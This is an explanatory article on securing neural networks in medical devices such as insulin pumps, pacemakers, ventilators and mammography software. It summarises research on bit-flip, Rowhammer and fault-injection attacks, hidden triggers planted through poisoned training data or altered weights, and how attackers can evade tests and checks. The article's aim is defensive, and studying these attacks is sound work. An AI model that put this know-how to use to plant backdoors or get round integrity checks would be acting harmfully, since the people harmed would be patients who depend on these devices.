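Checks on the sensor reading cannot help if the attack comes later. Suppose a person's glucose is 110 mg/dL, the sensor measures it correctly, and the reading passes every check. The pump may still deliver insulin the person doesn't need if someone has tampered with the weights, the computation, the result, an update or the network's training. Changing a single setting can be enough. For example, a calibration factor of 1.8 instead of 1.0 would turn 110 into 198 before the number reaches the network.

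### What one flipped bit does

Small devices often store each weight in eight bits to save memory and power, a technique called quantization. In the usual format, the bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the weight is the sum of the values whose bit is 1. The number 5 is 4 + 1, or 00000101. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes

10000101 = −128 + 4 + 1 = −123

If the lowest bit flips instead, the weight becomes 4, which would hardly matter.

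The software multiplies these whole numbers by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23. If the network multiplies this weight by an input of 2, the contribution to the score falls from 0.10 to −2.46. If a score above zero means an abnormal rhythm, a heart trace that scored 1.5 would now score −1.06, and the device would report a normal rhythm.

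A single bit flip can change a weight more in larger number formats. In the 32-bit floating-point format common in training, one flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Bits also flip by accident. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin, 2024) lists ageing, temperature changes and memory write errors among the causes. Accidental flips hit bits at random, and most bits in a large network matter little, but an attacker may be able to target the bits that matter more.

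### Bit flips on servers and desktop computers

Most research on deliberate bit flips uses Rowhammer, an effect in a computer's main memory. If a program accesses certain rows of memory cells fast enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program can thus change data it has no permission to write.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also rent out. They could flip only eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested, but a single flip in a sensitive position cut the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to run a program on the same card, and the card's error correction was switched off.

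*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantized networks keep a few numbers at higher precision, and that bit flips in these do far more damage than flips in the 8-bit weights. Researchers had regarded 8-bit storage as some protection because a flip can change an 8-bit weight only by a limited amount, but that limit does not apply to the higher-precision numbers. In one image network, a random flip among the higher-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a random flip among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

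On a desktop computer with current software, their attack typically reduced four language models to chance accuracy and one image network from 96% accuracy to 21%. The attack did not require knowledge of the weights, so keeping them secret would not have prevented it. Some of the networks were small enough for a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor found in a pump, but they did not test any of them on one.

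A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice than a network that has plainly stopped working, because the network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping a single bit is enough to plant a backdoor in a finished network, with no access to its training.

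Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering the Diagnosis*, tried the idea on medical images. Flipping 20 bits in a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 86.8%. When they added a small white square to the corner of each image, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 82.5% of the time. The paper's results table also lists 82.5% as the network's accuracy, so it is not entirely clear what the figure measures. Comparable flips reduced another network's accuracy to 10%, which any clinic would notice, so the attack's stealth depended on the network. The team changed the bits in software on server hardware and did not carry out Rowhammer itself.

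Simulations of this kind make the attack look easier than it is, because they let the researcher flip any bit. In real memory, few cells can be flipped, and *BridgeHammer* (2026) notes that attacks planned around ideal bits may also flip unintended ones.

Diagnostic software on a shared server is the most plausible medical target for Rowhammer. An insulin pump is a less likely target because its microcontroller normally runs only the manufacturer's programs and usually keeps the model's weights in types of memory that Rowhammer does not affect.

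### Faults in small embedded processors

An attacker usually has to be close to a microcontroller to disturb it. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes how a laser changed single bits as a 32-bit microcontroller read them from memory. Electromagnetic pulses are less precise, but an attacker can use them without opening the chip.

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired one pulse at a memory chip of the kind used in embedded devices while it held the weights of image networks. The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits. Networks with floating-point weights lost nearly all their accuracy, but the largest network with 8-bit weights still reached about 70%, roughly its normal level. This is consistent with the desktop results, because the pulse scattered its damage over the whole memory, whereas Abumandour's team targeted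 the few numbers that matter most. A manufacturer that tests only with random faults could therefore conclude that its 8-bit network is much safer than it is. The networks in Breier's experiment ran on a separate graphics card, so only the memory was embedded hardware.

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, combined two attacks on neural networks running on a complete microcontroller of a common type. The networks recognised handwritten digits and small photographs. Someone first plants a backdoor, either by tampering with the training examples or by editing the finished weights. The attacker later triggers it with a pulse that changes one value inside the calculation, so the image needs no special pattern. With that change, the networks gave the chosen label at least 95% of the time. Without it, they were as accurate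 as ordinary networks.

Earlier attacks on embedded hardware, which the paper reviews, mostly caused errors without letting the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gave. This attack is more dangerous but harder to carry out. The attacker must interfere with the network before delivery, practise on an identical chip, and then bring equipment close to the device, perhaps for several attempts. The researchers also added a signal to the device's program that showed them when to fire, whereas a real attacker would have to work out the timing.

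None of these experiments used a medical product, so their success rates may not carry over to one. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that even fault rates measured on programmable prototype chips do not apply directly to finished chips. An attacker who can hold a probe against an insulin pump while a patient is wearing it could probably also press its buttons.

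### Checksums, keyed codes and signatures

The simplest way to detect a changed weight is to store a checksum. For a network with three weights, 5, 12 and 7, the checksum could be their sum, 24. If the 5 accidentally becomes −123, the sum becomes −104 and the device detects the error. An attacker who can write to the same memory can change the weight and then replace 24 with −104, so the device doesn't detect the change.

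Real devices use better checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which catches many more kinds of accidental error, but anyone can recompute it. In its 2023 guidance, quoted in *Comply with FDA Device Security Requirements*, the FDA tells manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security, because CRCs protect against noise and interference but not against a malicious person.

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same value. It has the same weakness if the attacker can overwrite the stored hash. The protection comes from a secret:

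| Check value | Who can make a valid one for altered weights |
|---|---|
| Checksum or plain hash | Anyone |
| Keyed code | Anyone with the secret key, which the device must also store |
| Digital signature | Only the holder of the private key, which can stay with the manufacturer |

A keyed code is quick to calculate, but if all pumps of one type share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one pump can forge weights for all the others. With a signature, the device needs only the public key, which does not have to be secret. An attacker who replaced that key could make the device accept forged weights, so the device has to keep it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

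### Verified start-up and signed updates

In a verified start-up, the device first runs a small program stored in permanent memory. Each program checks the signature of the next before running it, until the whole system has loaded. These checks have to cover the neural network too. If the device loads the weights and calibration factors without verifying them, an intruder can change the dose without altering any program.

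Updates need the same check and a few more. In *Medical Devices*, written for the security company NCC Group, Hyde (2023) calls a poorly designed update function a prime route of attack. If the device checked only the signature, an attacker could reinstall an older model that the manufacturer had also signed and that may have a known flaw. The device should therefore refuse any version number lower than its current one. If a new model is worse, the manufacturer can sign the old weights again under a higher number. The signature should also cover the type of device and the matching preprocessing software, because genuine weights for an adult's pump could be dangerous in a child's.

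The FDA counts the servers that distribute updates as part of the medical device system. Keeping the private key off these servers helps, because an intruder there could then withhold an update but not forge one. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain to users how to restore an authenticated configuration, so that a hospital can recover after somebody tampers with the settings.

### Changes after start-up

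A start-up check verifies the signature of the stored model file, but the device computes with a copy in working memory. Rowhammer changes the copy and leaves the file intact, so the signature remains valid while the outputs are wrong.

The device can recheck its copy of the weights during operation. If an insulin system does this once an hour and doses every five minutes, up to 12 doses could depend on altered weights before the device detects the change. Checking before every dose would reduce this to almost none, though an attacker might still alter the weights between the check and the calculation.

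Error-correcting memory works continuously, storing extra bits with each group of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. It would stop many single flips, but *BARE-AI* (2026) points out that clusters of flips can evade simple codes. It also somewhat reduces speed and usable memory, and Lin and colleagues report that large cloud providers let customers turn it off on graphics cards. A hospital that rents such a card for diagnosis should leave error correction on.

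Isolated execution puts the network, its weights and the dose calculation in a part of the device that other programs can't read or write. An intruder who takes over the screen software can't disturb the inference, but could still replace the dose on its way to the pump. To prevent this, the isolated part should attach a keyed code to each dose, and the pump should check the code.

Isolating programs by permissions alone does not stop Rowhammer if they share a memory chip, because the attack can change another program's data without accessing it directly. A separate processor with its own memory is safer. Hommes and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers used physical faults to break into isolated areas of ordinary processors.

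The code that runs the network needs the same protection as the weights. According to *ObfusBFA* (2025), one flipped bit in a shared software library can disrupt every neural network that uses it.

Remote attestation lets another computer check a device's software and weights. For example, a hospital server sends a pump a random number. A protected component in the pump calculates a hash of the software and weights, signs it together with the random number, and returns the result. The server compares the hash with the approved one, and the random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old response. A hospital with 200 pumps can use this to quickly find any that run something unexpected. However, many systems calculate the hash only at start-up, so a matching hash may not reveal later changes. A device in a patient's home also can't be checked this way unless the manufacturer provides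 a server.

### Repeated computation

A brief pulse may spoil one calculation and leave no trace in memory. The device can catch this by calculating twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues tested a version in which each run adds a different random number and later removes it:

x = (x + r₁) − r₁ and x = (x + r₂) − r₂

Without a fault, both runs return x. They used this method to protect the step that copies data into the network, then fired 500 pulses at that step. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of the attempts, and no attack succeeded.

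Two well-timed pulses could still defeat this method. The researchers' equipment could not fire them quickly enough, but faster equipment exists. The method also replaces one instruction with ten for the multiplications that make up most of an inference, so the network would run roughly ten times slower.

Running the network twice does not help if the weights have changed, because both runs then give the same wrong answer. A second network with its own weights can detect the change. When Abumandour and colleagues tested a defence of this type, it flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack, but it could not recover the correct outputs. An insulin system with this defence could detect that a dose was unreliable but could not calculate the correct one.

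### Tests during and between therapies

Becker's earlier work on neural networks in medical devices, from 2019, takes the more direct approach of testing the network's behaviour. He describes combining online tests, which run at regular intervals during therapy, with offline tests, which run when the device is not treating anyone. The tests are meant to detect undesired behaviour, since internal errors or environmental influences can cause wrong inferences.

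Behavioural tests can find faults that signature checks miss. If a damaged circuit multiplies wrongly, the weights are still genuine and every signature is valid, but a test may show a wrong output.

They are weaker against someone who knows what they contain. Suppose a device tests its dosing network with stored glucose values of 80, 120, 180 and 240 mg/dL and compares the outputs with the expected doses. One unit inside the network calculates

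h = max(0, glucose − 250)

and adds 0.01 × h to the dose. For all four test values, h is zero. An attacker who changes 0.01 to 0.10 therefore passes every test, but a patient with a glucose of 300 receives an extra 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 units of insulin.

More tests help against accidents. If a fault affects a share p of all inputs, the chance that k randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that 300 tests all miss a fault is about 5% if the fault affects 1% of inputs, and 99.97% if it is a hidden trigger that affects one input in a million. An attacker who knows the test inputs can make a change that affects none of them.

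Periodic tests also miss a change that an attacker makes after one test and reverses before the next, or a pulse during a single real inference. They would not detect a program that replaces the dose after the network has calculated it correctly. If the expected answers are stored in ordinary memory, an intruder could change those too.

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. The manufacturer can store many more test inputs than the device uses in one session, choose among them unpredictably, and keep the answers in protected memory. As well as these tests, the device needs a signature check on the weights, which covers every bit, including those that no test input uses. In the example, the signature check would have caught the change from 0.01 to 0.10 immediately.

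### Why a signed model can still contain a hidden trigger

A signature depends only on the bytes in the finished file, so it cannot show whether somebody altered the training examples before the manufacturer signed it.

In one experiment, Hommes and colleagues planted the trigger by altering 10% of the training examples. The resulting networks still read more than 99% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. A manufacturer that measured only accuracy would have approved and signed such a network, and verified start-up and attestation would then accept it.

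If an attacker adds a trigger by flipping a bit after the model is signed, the weights no longer match the signature. The device can detect this if it checks its working copy of the weights.

Protection against poisoned training has to start earlier. A manufacturer can sign each version of the training data, record who labelled it, and restrict who can change it. It can also keep a separate set of test data that nobody involved in training can alter, though this would reveal a trigger only if the test data contained it. Most software that searches networks for triggers is designed for triggers that are patterns in the input, so the fault-based trigger could evade four widely used methods. Hommes and colleagues found that such methods can be extended to detect it, but only with strong assumptions about the fault.

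### Power, timing and age

A hospital server can run nearly all these protections, but a small device can run only some of them. If inference uses 2% of a pump's battery, a protection that multiplies that energy use by ten raises it to 20%, which may be tolerable. If inference uses 15%, the same increase exceeds the battery's capacity. Energy use matters even more in an implant, because replacing it requires surgery. Hyde considers an attack that only drains the battery to be serious in devices that could badly harm a patient. A protection can make such an attack easier. For example, if an implant checks the signature on every update it receives, a stranger may be able to drain its battery by repeatedly sending false updates. The implant should therefore limit how often it accepts update attempts.

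Whether a device has time to check all its weights before each inference depends on the network's size and the treatment. A small processor that hashes one megabyte per second would check an 11-kilobyte dosing network in about a hundredth of a second, a negligible part of a five-minute cycle. A 20-megabyte network would take 20 seconds, during which a ventilator may deliver five breaths. The ventilator could instead check a small part of the weights before each inference and cover the whole network every few minutes, but an altered weight might then go unnoticed for that long.

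Age is the hardest limit to design for, because medical devices often stay in use much longer than the three to five years for which many consumer products receive support. During that time, a signature method may become weak or a key may leak. Replacing either takes more than a routine patch. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, quotes the FDA as saying that changes to authentication, encryption or the update process may require a new submission. A manufacturer should therefore build in a second public key, and room for a longer one, before selling the first device.

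After support ends, the manufacturer may no longer provide patches, and the FDA expects the risk to users to grow. Verified start-up can make this worse, because a device that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer will reject a software fix from the hospital or another company, even if the manufacturer no longer exists.

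## Limiting the harm a wrong inference can do

A glucose system with a single sensor can't rule out a false reading, so its designer has to expect that an attacker will sometimes change an inference. The designer can instead aim to make the change harmless by keeping the dose under attack within a range that is safe for the patient (d′ ∈ S), even if it differs from the dose without the attack (d′ = d no longer has to hold). A device can try to do this by limiting its output, checking each output with a separate monitor, or switching to a simpler controller when something goes wrong.

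### A falsified insulin dose

Suppose a person's target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. Their glucose is 90, so they need no insulin. An attacker falsifies the readings, the neural network predicts 310, and the system calculates

dose = (310 − 110) / 50 = 4 units

For someone who starts at 90, this is an overdose that could kill.

Now suppose the pump never delivers more than one unit at a time. The person's glucose still falls to

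90 − 1 × 50 = 40 mg/dL

Doctors usually call anything below 70 low, and at 40 a person may become confused or have a seizure. To keep this person from falling below 70, the cap would have to be (90 − 70) / 50 = 0.4 units. But someone whose glucose is really 310 needs four units, and 0.4 would bring them down only to 290. No fixed cap suits both people, and the pump can't distinguish them if its only reading comes from the attacker.

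Repeated doses also add up. At one dose every five minutes, a cap of 0.4 units per dose allows 4.8 units in an hour. That is more than the original overdose, so the limit has to apply to the total.

Both problems become manageable if the device has a measurement that the attacker cannot change, such as a fingertip test that the wearer enters directly into the pump. Let g be that reading, e the meter's largest likely error, and I the insulin still acting at the time of the test plus everything delivered since. The pump can then require

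I ≤ (g − e − 70) / 50

If e is 10 mg/dL, a fingertip reading of 90 mg/dL limits the total to 0.2 units of insulin, however high the sensor's readings are. A fingertip reading of 310 mg/dL allows 4.6 units, which is enough for a person who needs four.

The total has to include insulin that has already finished working. After four units have acted, the person's glucose is no longer 310, but a pump that counted only active insulin would use the old reading to allow another 4.6 units. With the full count, it can deliver only 0.6 units more before another test is needed. The extra testing is a nuisance for the wearer, and the formula still leaves out meals, exercise and the background insulin that people with type 1 diabetes need all day, so a real system would need a model of the patient and wider margins.

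An upper limit on insulin delivery also doesn't stop an attacker from withholding insulin by reporting a glucose level of 90 when the true value is 310. A guaranteed minimum rate would slow the resulting harm, though it adds some risk when glucose really is low.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from a sensor's feedback. It recommends that manufacturers explain how the design complies with a drug's labelling, such as the maximum rate and the cumulative amount over time. It also lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards to consider, but gives no specific recommendations on machine learning.

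Some controllers are designed to guarantee that glucose itself, and not just the dose, stays within limits. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and Das, 2026) describes one such insulin controller, which needs no detailed model of the patient. The paper derives conditions under which the guarantee holds, provided that meals and estimation errors stay within stated bounds. In the example above, the attacker creates an estimation error of 220 mg/dL. A bound wide enough to include that error would leave the controller very little room to treat any patient.

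### What each safeguard has to trust

| Safeguard | What it does | What an attacker must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Cuts any dose or setting to a permitted value | The limit, the component that applies it, and the path from there to the patient |
| Safety monitor | Checks each output against the patient's condition | All of the above, and the monitor's own measurement |
| Fallback controller | Takes over after the device detects a fault | The fault detection, the switch, and the controller's program, settings and inputs |

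A limit protects the patient only if it is applied after the last point the attacker can reach. If the phone app applies a one-unit limit, an attacker who can send commands directly to the pump can still order ten units. A limit inside the pump would stop this, unless the attacker can also change the pump's settings.

A safety monitor is a separate, simpler component, so engineers can check it more thoroughly than the neural network. It might compare each proposed dose with the conventional insulin rule and block any that differ by more than half a unit. This would catch a dose caused by altered weights but not the four-unit overdose above, because the conventional rule also gives four units for a glucose reading of 310. The monitor therefore needs its own source of data, as well as its own program, to be independent of the attack.

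A fallback controller that replaces the network with a simple formula helps if somebody has tampered with the network, but if the input is false, the formula makes the same mistake. A fallback that delivers a preset background rate avoids this by ignoring the sensor, but the patient loses the benefit of automatic dosing while it runs. The FDA defines a fallback mode as one that a device enters after detecting a fault, so a false reading that looks normal never triggers it. Input anomaly detectors could trigger it, but they miss some attacks.

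### Control limits in intensive care

Kühn and colleagues built output limits into their automatic treatment for severe lung failure. A software layer in each device's control unit checks every command before it takes effect. If a command lies outside the limits, the layer can substitute the nearest permitted value, and it notifies the other programs when it does.

The controller needs a signal when the safety layer limits its command. Suppose it orders a higher blood flow, the layer caps the flow, and the patient's oxygen stays low. A controller that adds up past errors will keep increasing its demand, and when the oxygen recovers, it will take too long to reduce it. Engineers have a standard correction for this in simple controllers. Kühn and colleagues warn that the correction is far harder in complex or nonlinear controllers and may not be possible, which is a problem for neural networks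 because they are nonlinear.

The limits can change during treatment, for instance when a malfunction restricts what the blood pump can safely do. Fixed limits would have to suit the worst case, so they would often be too tight. But adjustable limits give an attacker another target. In this system, the limits may travel over the same internal wiring as the commands, so someone with write access to that wiring might be able to raise a limit and then send a command within the new limit.

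The wider software architecture had run for more than four years in laboratory and live experiments. The team had tried the limiting layer only on the ventilator, as an example, and had not tested it against an attacker.

Someone also has to choose the limits. Henn and colleagues propose simulating how different patients would respond to every behaviour the automation could theoretically show, including overreactions, and not just the behaviour its designers expect. They then compare the results with limits for each patient. The analysis suits security well because it does not depend on why a ventilator makes a bad adjustment.

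Testing every combination of patient and settings would take too long, so the paper's first example uses 27 combinations of height, weight, breathing rate and pressure. Its statistical design, called Box–Behnken, leaves out combinations where all four values are extreme at once. That is reasonable for a first look at accidents, but an attacker could choose one of those combinations on purpose.

### Control barrier functions

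A fixed limit is the same whether the patient is well or close to danger. A control barrier function tightens it as the danger approaches. Ohemeng and Sheldon combined one with their network for restoring disturbed heart traces, to protect a patient whose pacemaker accepts commands from someone with stolen credentials. If x is the heart rate and 140 beats per minute the highest safe value, they define

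h(x) = 140 − x

so that h is positive while the patient is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a pacing command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ sets how fast the heart rate may approach the limit. Far below 140 it may rise quickly, near 140 only slowly, and at 140 not at all. When a command would break this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

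In the test, the attacker sent a command for 300 beats per minute and the filter reduced it to 140. Without the filter, the command went through unchanged even when the heart trace had been restored, because the restoration network does not process commands.

The result is less impressive once the numbers are in the formula. Leaving out random variation, the paper's model of the heart simplifies to

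rate of change of x = 0.8 × (u − x)

where u is the commanded rate. The value of γ is also 0.8, so the rule becomes

0.8 × (u − x) ≤ 0.8 × (140 − x), which means u ≤ 140

The heart rate cancels out, so in this experiment the barrier function did exactly what a fixed cap of 140 would have done. One advantage is that a false heart trace can't loosen the limit. With γ at 0.4, the limit would depend on the heart rate. It would be 110 for a patient at 80 beats per minute, but an attacker who made the device read 130 could raise it to 135. A barrier function that adapts to the patient therefore needs a trusted measurement, as the insulin limit does.

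The barrier also sets only an upper limit. A command to pace at zero satisfies u ≤ 140, and in the paper's model the heart rate would then fall towards zero. Ohemeng and Sheldon overstate the protection when they write that their filter makes harm from the pacing hardware "mathematically impossible". Even the guarantee for the upper limit does not account for the random variation in their heart model.

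The work was a simulation that used the one-line heart model and ran on Google's Colab cloud service, without a pacemaker or a real theft of credentials. The whole process took 2.09 milliseconds per cycle there, which shows that the calculation is light but not that an implant could do it. The paper gives the barrier filter's share as 1.33 milliseconds in one place and 0.05 in another. The assumed power of 3.5 watts would be far too much for a pacemaker, whose battery has to last for years.

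It is also unclear when the filter operates. In one passage it starts after the system detects an anomaly, while in others it checks every command. A designer should have it check every command, because a filter that starts only after a neural network detects an attack will not run if the network misses the attack.

### Choosing a safe state

When a device detects a fault, it should enter a safe state, the condition that does the patient least harm. A pump delivering a painkiller can usually stop and sound an alarm, but a ventilator has to keep delivering breaths while it sounds an alarm. Some part of the ventilator must therefore keep working without the network, the hospital's computers or the suspect data.

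A device can limit the harm from a wrong inference by freezing its settings, but an attacker may have spent the previous hour moving them in a harmful direction. Returning to the last settings a clinician confirmed would be safer, though these may be hours old and the patient's condition may have changed since. A ventilator could use them with a separate pressure limit and an alarm, so that they only have to be tolerable until somebody arrives.

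Choosing a safe state is harder when several machines treat one patient. In the system that Kühn and colleagues describe, the control unit attached to each treatment device is responsible for a safe state, so the central controller can fail without leaving the device uncontrolled. But if the blood pump slows down, the ventilator may have to compensate, and a cautious default for the ventilator could then be wrong. Kühn and colleagues leave the choice of a stable state that suits the situation to future work.

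Leaving the safe state needs as much care as entering it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers define the conditions for switching between automatic modes and show users which mode is running. The device should probably also wait for a person to confirm the return to automatic control, because otherwise an attacker who can make a sensor look healthy again can restart the attack.

### Altered mammograms

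Manufacturers may argue that a clinician will notice a wrong output before it does any harm, but how likely this is depends partly on what the attacker changed. If the image was altered, the clinician is looking at false evidence too, as the radiologists were with the tampered CT scans. If only the network's output is wrong, the clinician can still check it against the genuine image.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether altered mammograms could cause a diagnostic network to make errors. They trained networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from images of cancers. The diagnostic network had classified 363 test images correctly, but it misdiagnosed 251 of the altered versions (69.1%). It misdiagnosed 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

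Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Each specialist identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The two who spent longest were among the less accurate overall, and accuracy did not increase with years of experience.

Training gave mixed results. The specialists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and then judged a new set. One detected 51% of the fakes, up from 35%, with little loss on genuine images. Another detected 65%, up from 51%, but recognised only 49% of the genuine images, down from 65%. The least experienced specialist detected 27% of the fakes, down from 44%.

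This older experiment used reduced-resolution images, and the specialists did not make diagnoses. They also lacked the earlier scans and notes that might expose a fake in a clinic. But they had been asked to look for fakes, which radiologists are not asked to do in routine work. In the 2026 study of AI-generated X-rays announced by RSNA, only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously spotted the fakes when they did not know the study's purpose.

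### Wrong suggestions on genuine images

When the image is genuine, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

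| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used real mammograms, so the evidence against each wrong suggestion was on the screen, but the suggestions did not come from a real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured responses to supposed advice and not to a product in use, so its percentages do not carry over directly to a clinic.

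Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, took part in a newer trial of a commercial AI product (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). They read 60 cases without the AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

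However, the readers sometimes overruled the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. An attacker who wants to cause harm would therefore do better to suppress a warning than to add a false one. A suppressed warning would also be harder to notice, since it looks just like an ordinary image with nothing to report.

Almost half the cases in this trial involved an AI error, far more than in routine screening, and all the readers read without AI first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study and reports that the researchers ask for caution in interpreting the results. But the trial used experienced readers and a real product, so the main objections to the 2023 experiment do not apply to it.

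Experience may protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When the AI marked harmless vessels, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. The groups are small and the tasks differ, so the contrast with the British trial is only suggestive.

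Clinicians who recognise a wrong inference may still act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with trainees in breast imaging who received wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

None of these studies involved an attack, but a wrong suggestion looks the same on the screen whatever caused it. Hospitals also have a good reason to keep using the AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading 150 mammography examinations distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with an approved AI product than without it.

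According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These are sensible measures against ordinary errors. But showing the probability is weak protection against an attacker, because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and someone who controls the output can also change the displayed probability.

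### Time to notice

Human review prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to act < time until harm

A radiologist usually has the best conditions for reviewing an AI's output. A wrong label on a mammogram doesn't injure anyone that day, and the radiologist can compare earlier images or ask a colleague. But the review may be short. Readers in the British trial took a median of 25 seconds for a case without AI marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. A hospital could ask radiologists for their verdict before showing them the AI's. This would at least preserve an independent opinion, although the trainees' behaviour suggests that some people would then abandon it.

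A patient at home has less information for judging whether a reading is wrong. Someone who sees a glucose reading of 310 mg/dL and a suggested dose of four units of insulin may feel well, but high glucose doesn't always cause symptoms, so feeling well doesn't show that the reading is wrong. A fingertip test would check it in a minute, but the patient needs a reason to doubt the sensor before taking one. If the reading is falsely high and they take the dose and fall asleep, they may not notice the resulting low glucose, which also impairs judgement. An app could require a fingertip test before any unusually large dose, so that the check doesn't depend on the patient suspecting an error.

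A closed-loop system that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Nobody reviews the doses individually, and the wearer sees few of the decisions. The FDA warns that users of such devices may monitor them less carefully and lose track of the patient's condition, and it recommends that clinical studies record how people respond when faults occur and fallback modes start. Henn and colleagues also expect clinicians outside the loop to respond more slowly.

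An alarm could alert a sleeping wearer, but it may depend on the data the attacker has falsified. If the sensor reports 310 mg/dL while the wearer's glucose falls to 40, the low-glucose alarm stays silent and the pump keeps delivering insulin. A partner in the same room might notice sweating or confusion. Someone who sleeps alone has to rely on the pump's cumulative dose limit or on an alarm with its own sensor.

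## How manufacturers show that the risk is controlled

A manufacturer that relies on a dose limit or a separate alarm has to convince a reviewer that the safeguard will still work during an attack. In the United States the reviewer works for the FDA, and in the European Union usually for a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Reviewers cannot test every false reading or altered weight, so they depend on the manufacturer's argument and supporting evidence.

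### From a claim to evidence

"The ventilator is secure" is too vague to check. Consider a hypothetical ventilator with an embedded neural network that adjusts the pressure of each breath. The ventilator measures pressure and airflow itself, but its blood oxygen readings come over the hospital network from another company's bedside monitor. The manufacturer could make this claim:

*An attacker on the hospital network cannot make the ventilator exceed the last pressure a clinician confirmed by more than 4 cmH₂O.*

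A reviewer can check this because it names the attacker, the output and the limit. Simpler claims support it:

- Every command to the valve passes through a limiter that enforces the 4 cmH₂O.
- Only someone at the ventilator's own control panel can confirm a new pressure.
- The limiter's program can change only through an update that the manufacturer has signed.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as a review of the limiter's code, attempts to confirm a pressure over the network, and attempts to install forged updates. The reviewer then looks for a way around the safeguards. If a technician's service port can send commands straight to the valve, the claim about the limiter is false, and the main claim fails too if an attacker can reach that port from the network.

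The FDA wants manufacturers to trace each threat through the risk assessment to the test results. It recommends tests such as fuzz testing (sending a device malformed or unexpected data) and vulnerability chaining (exploiting several weaknesses in sequence). It also wants manufacturers to report how independent the testers were of the designers. For connected devices, manufacturers are expected to explain how the design copes with an attack on many patients at once. In the FDA's example, a hospital's bedside monitors all restart together, and there are too few staff to watch every patient.

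### Probability and exploitability

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer estimates safety risk from the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a software fault freezes a ventilator for two seconds whenever the ventilator receives a particular malformed message. In ordinary use this happens about once in five years, and a two-second pause harms almost nobody, so the manufacturer may reasonably leave the fault in place. But an attacker who discovers the fault can send the message every two seconds, which stops the ventilator from delivering any breaths.

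Security assessors therefore judge how easily a flaw can be exploited and how badly a patient could be hurt. A flaw that anyone on the hospital network can exploit with a published program ranks above one that requires opening the device's housing. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The rating should allow for attackers improving. If a penetration tester, a specialist hired to break in, can exploit a flaw today, the agency expects attackers to become more capable of exploiting it over the device's life. It also wants manufacturers to design out any flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers already exploit.

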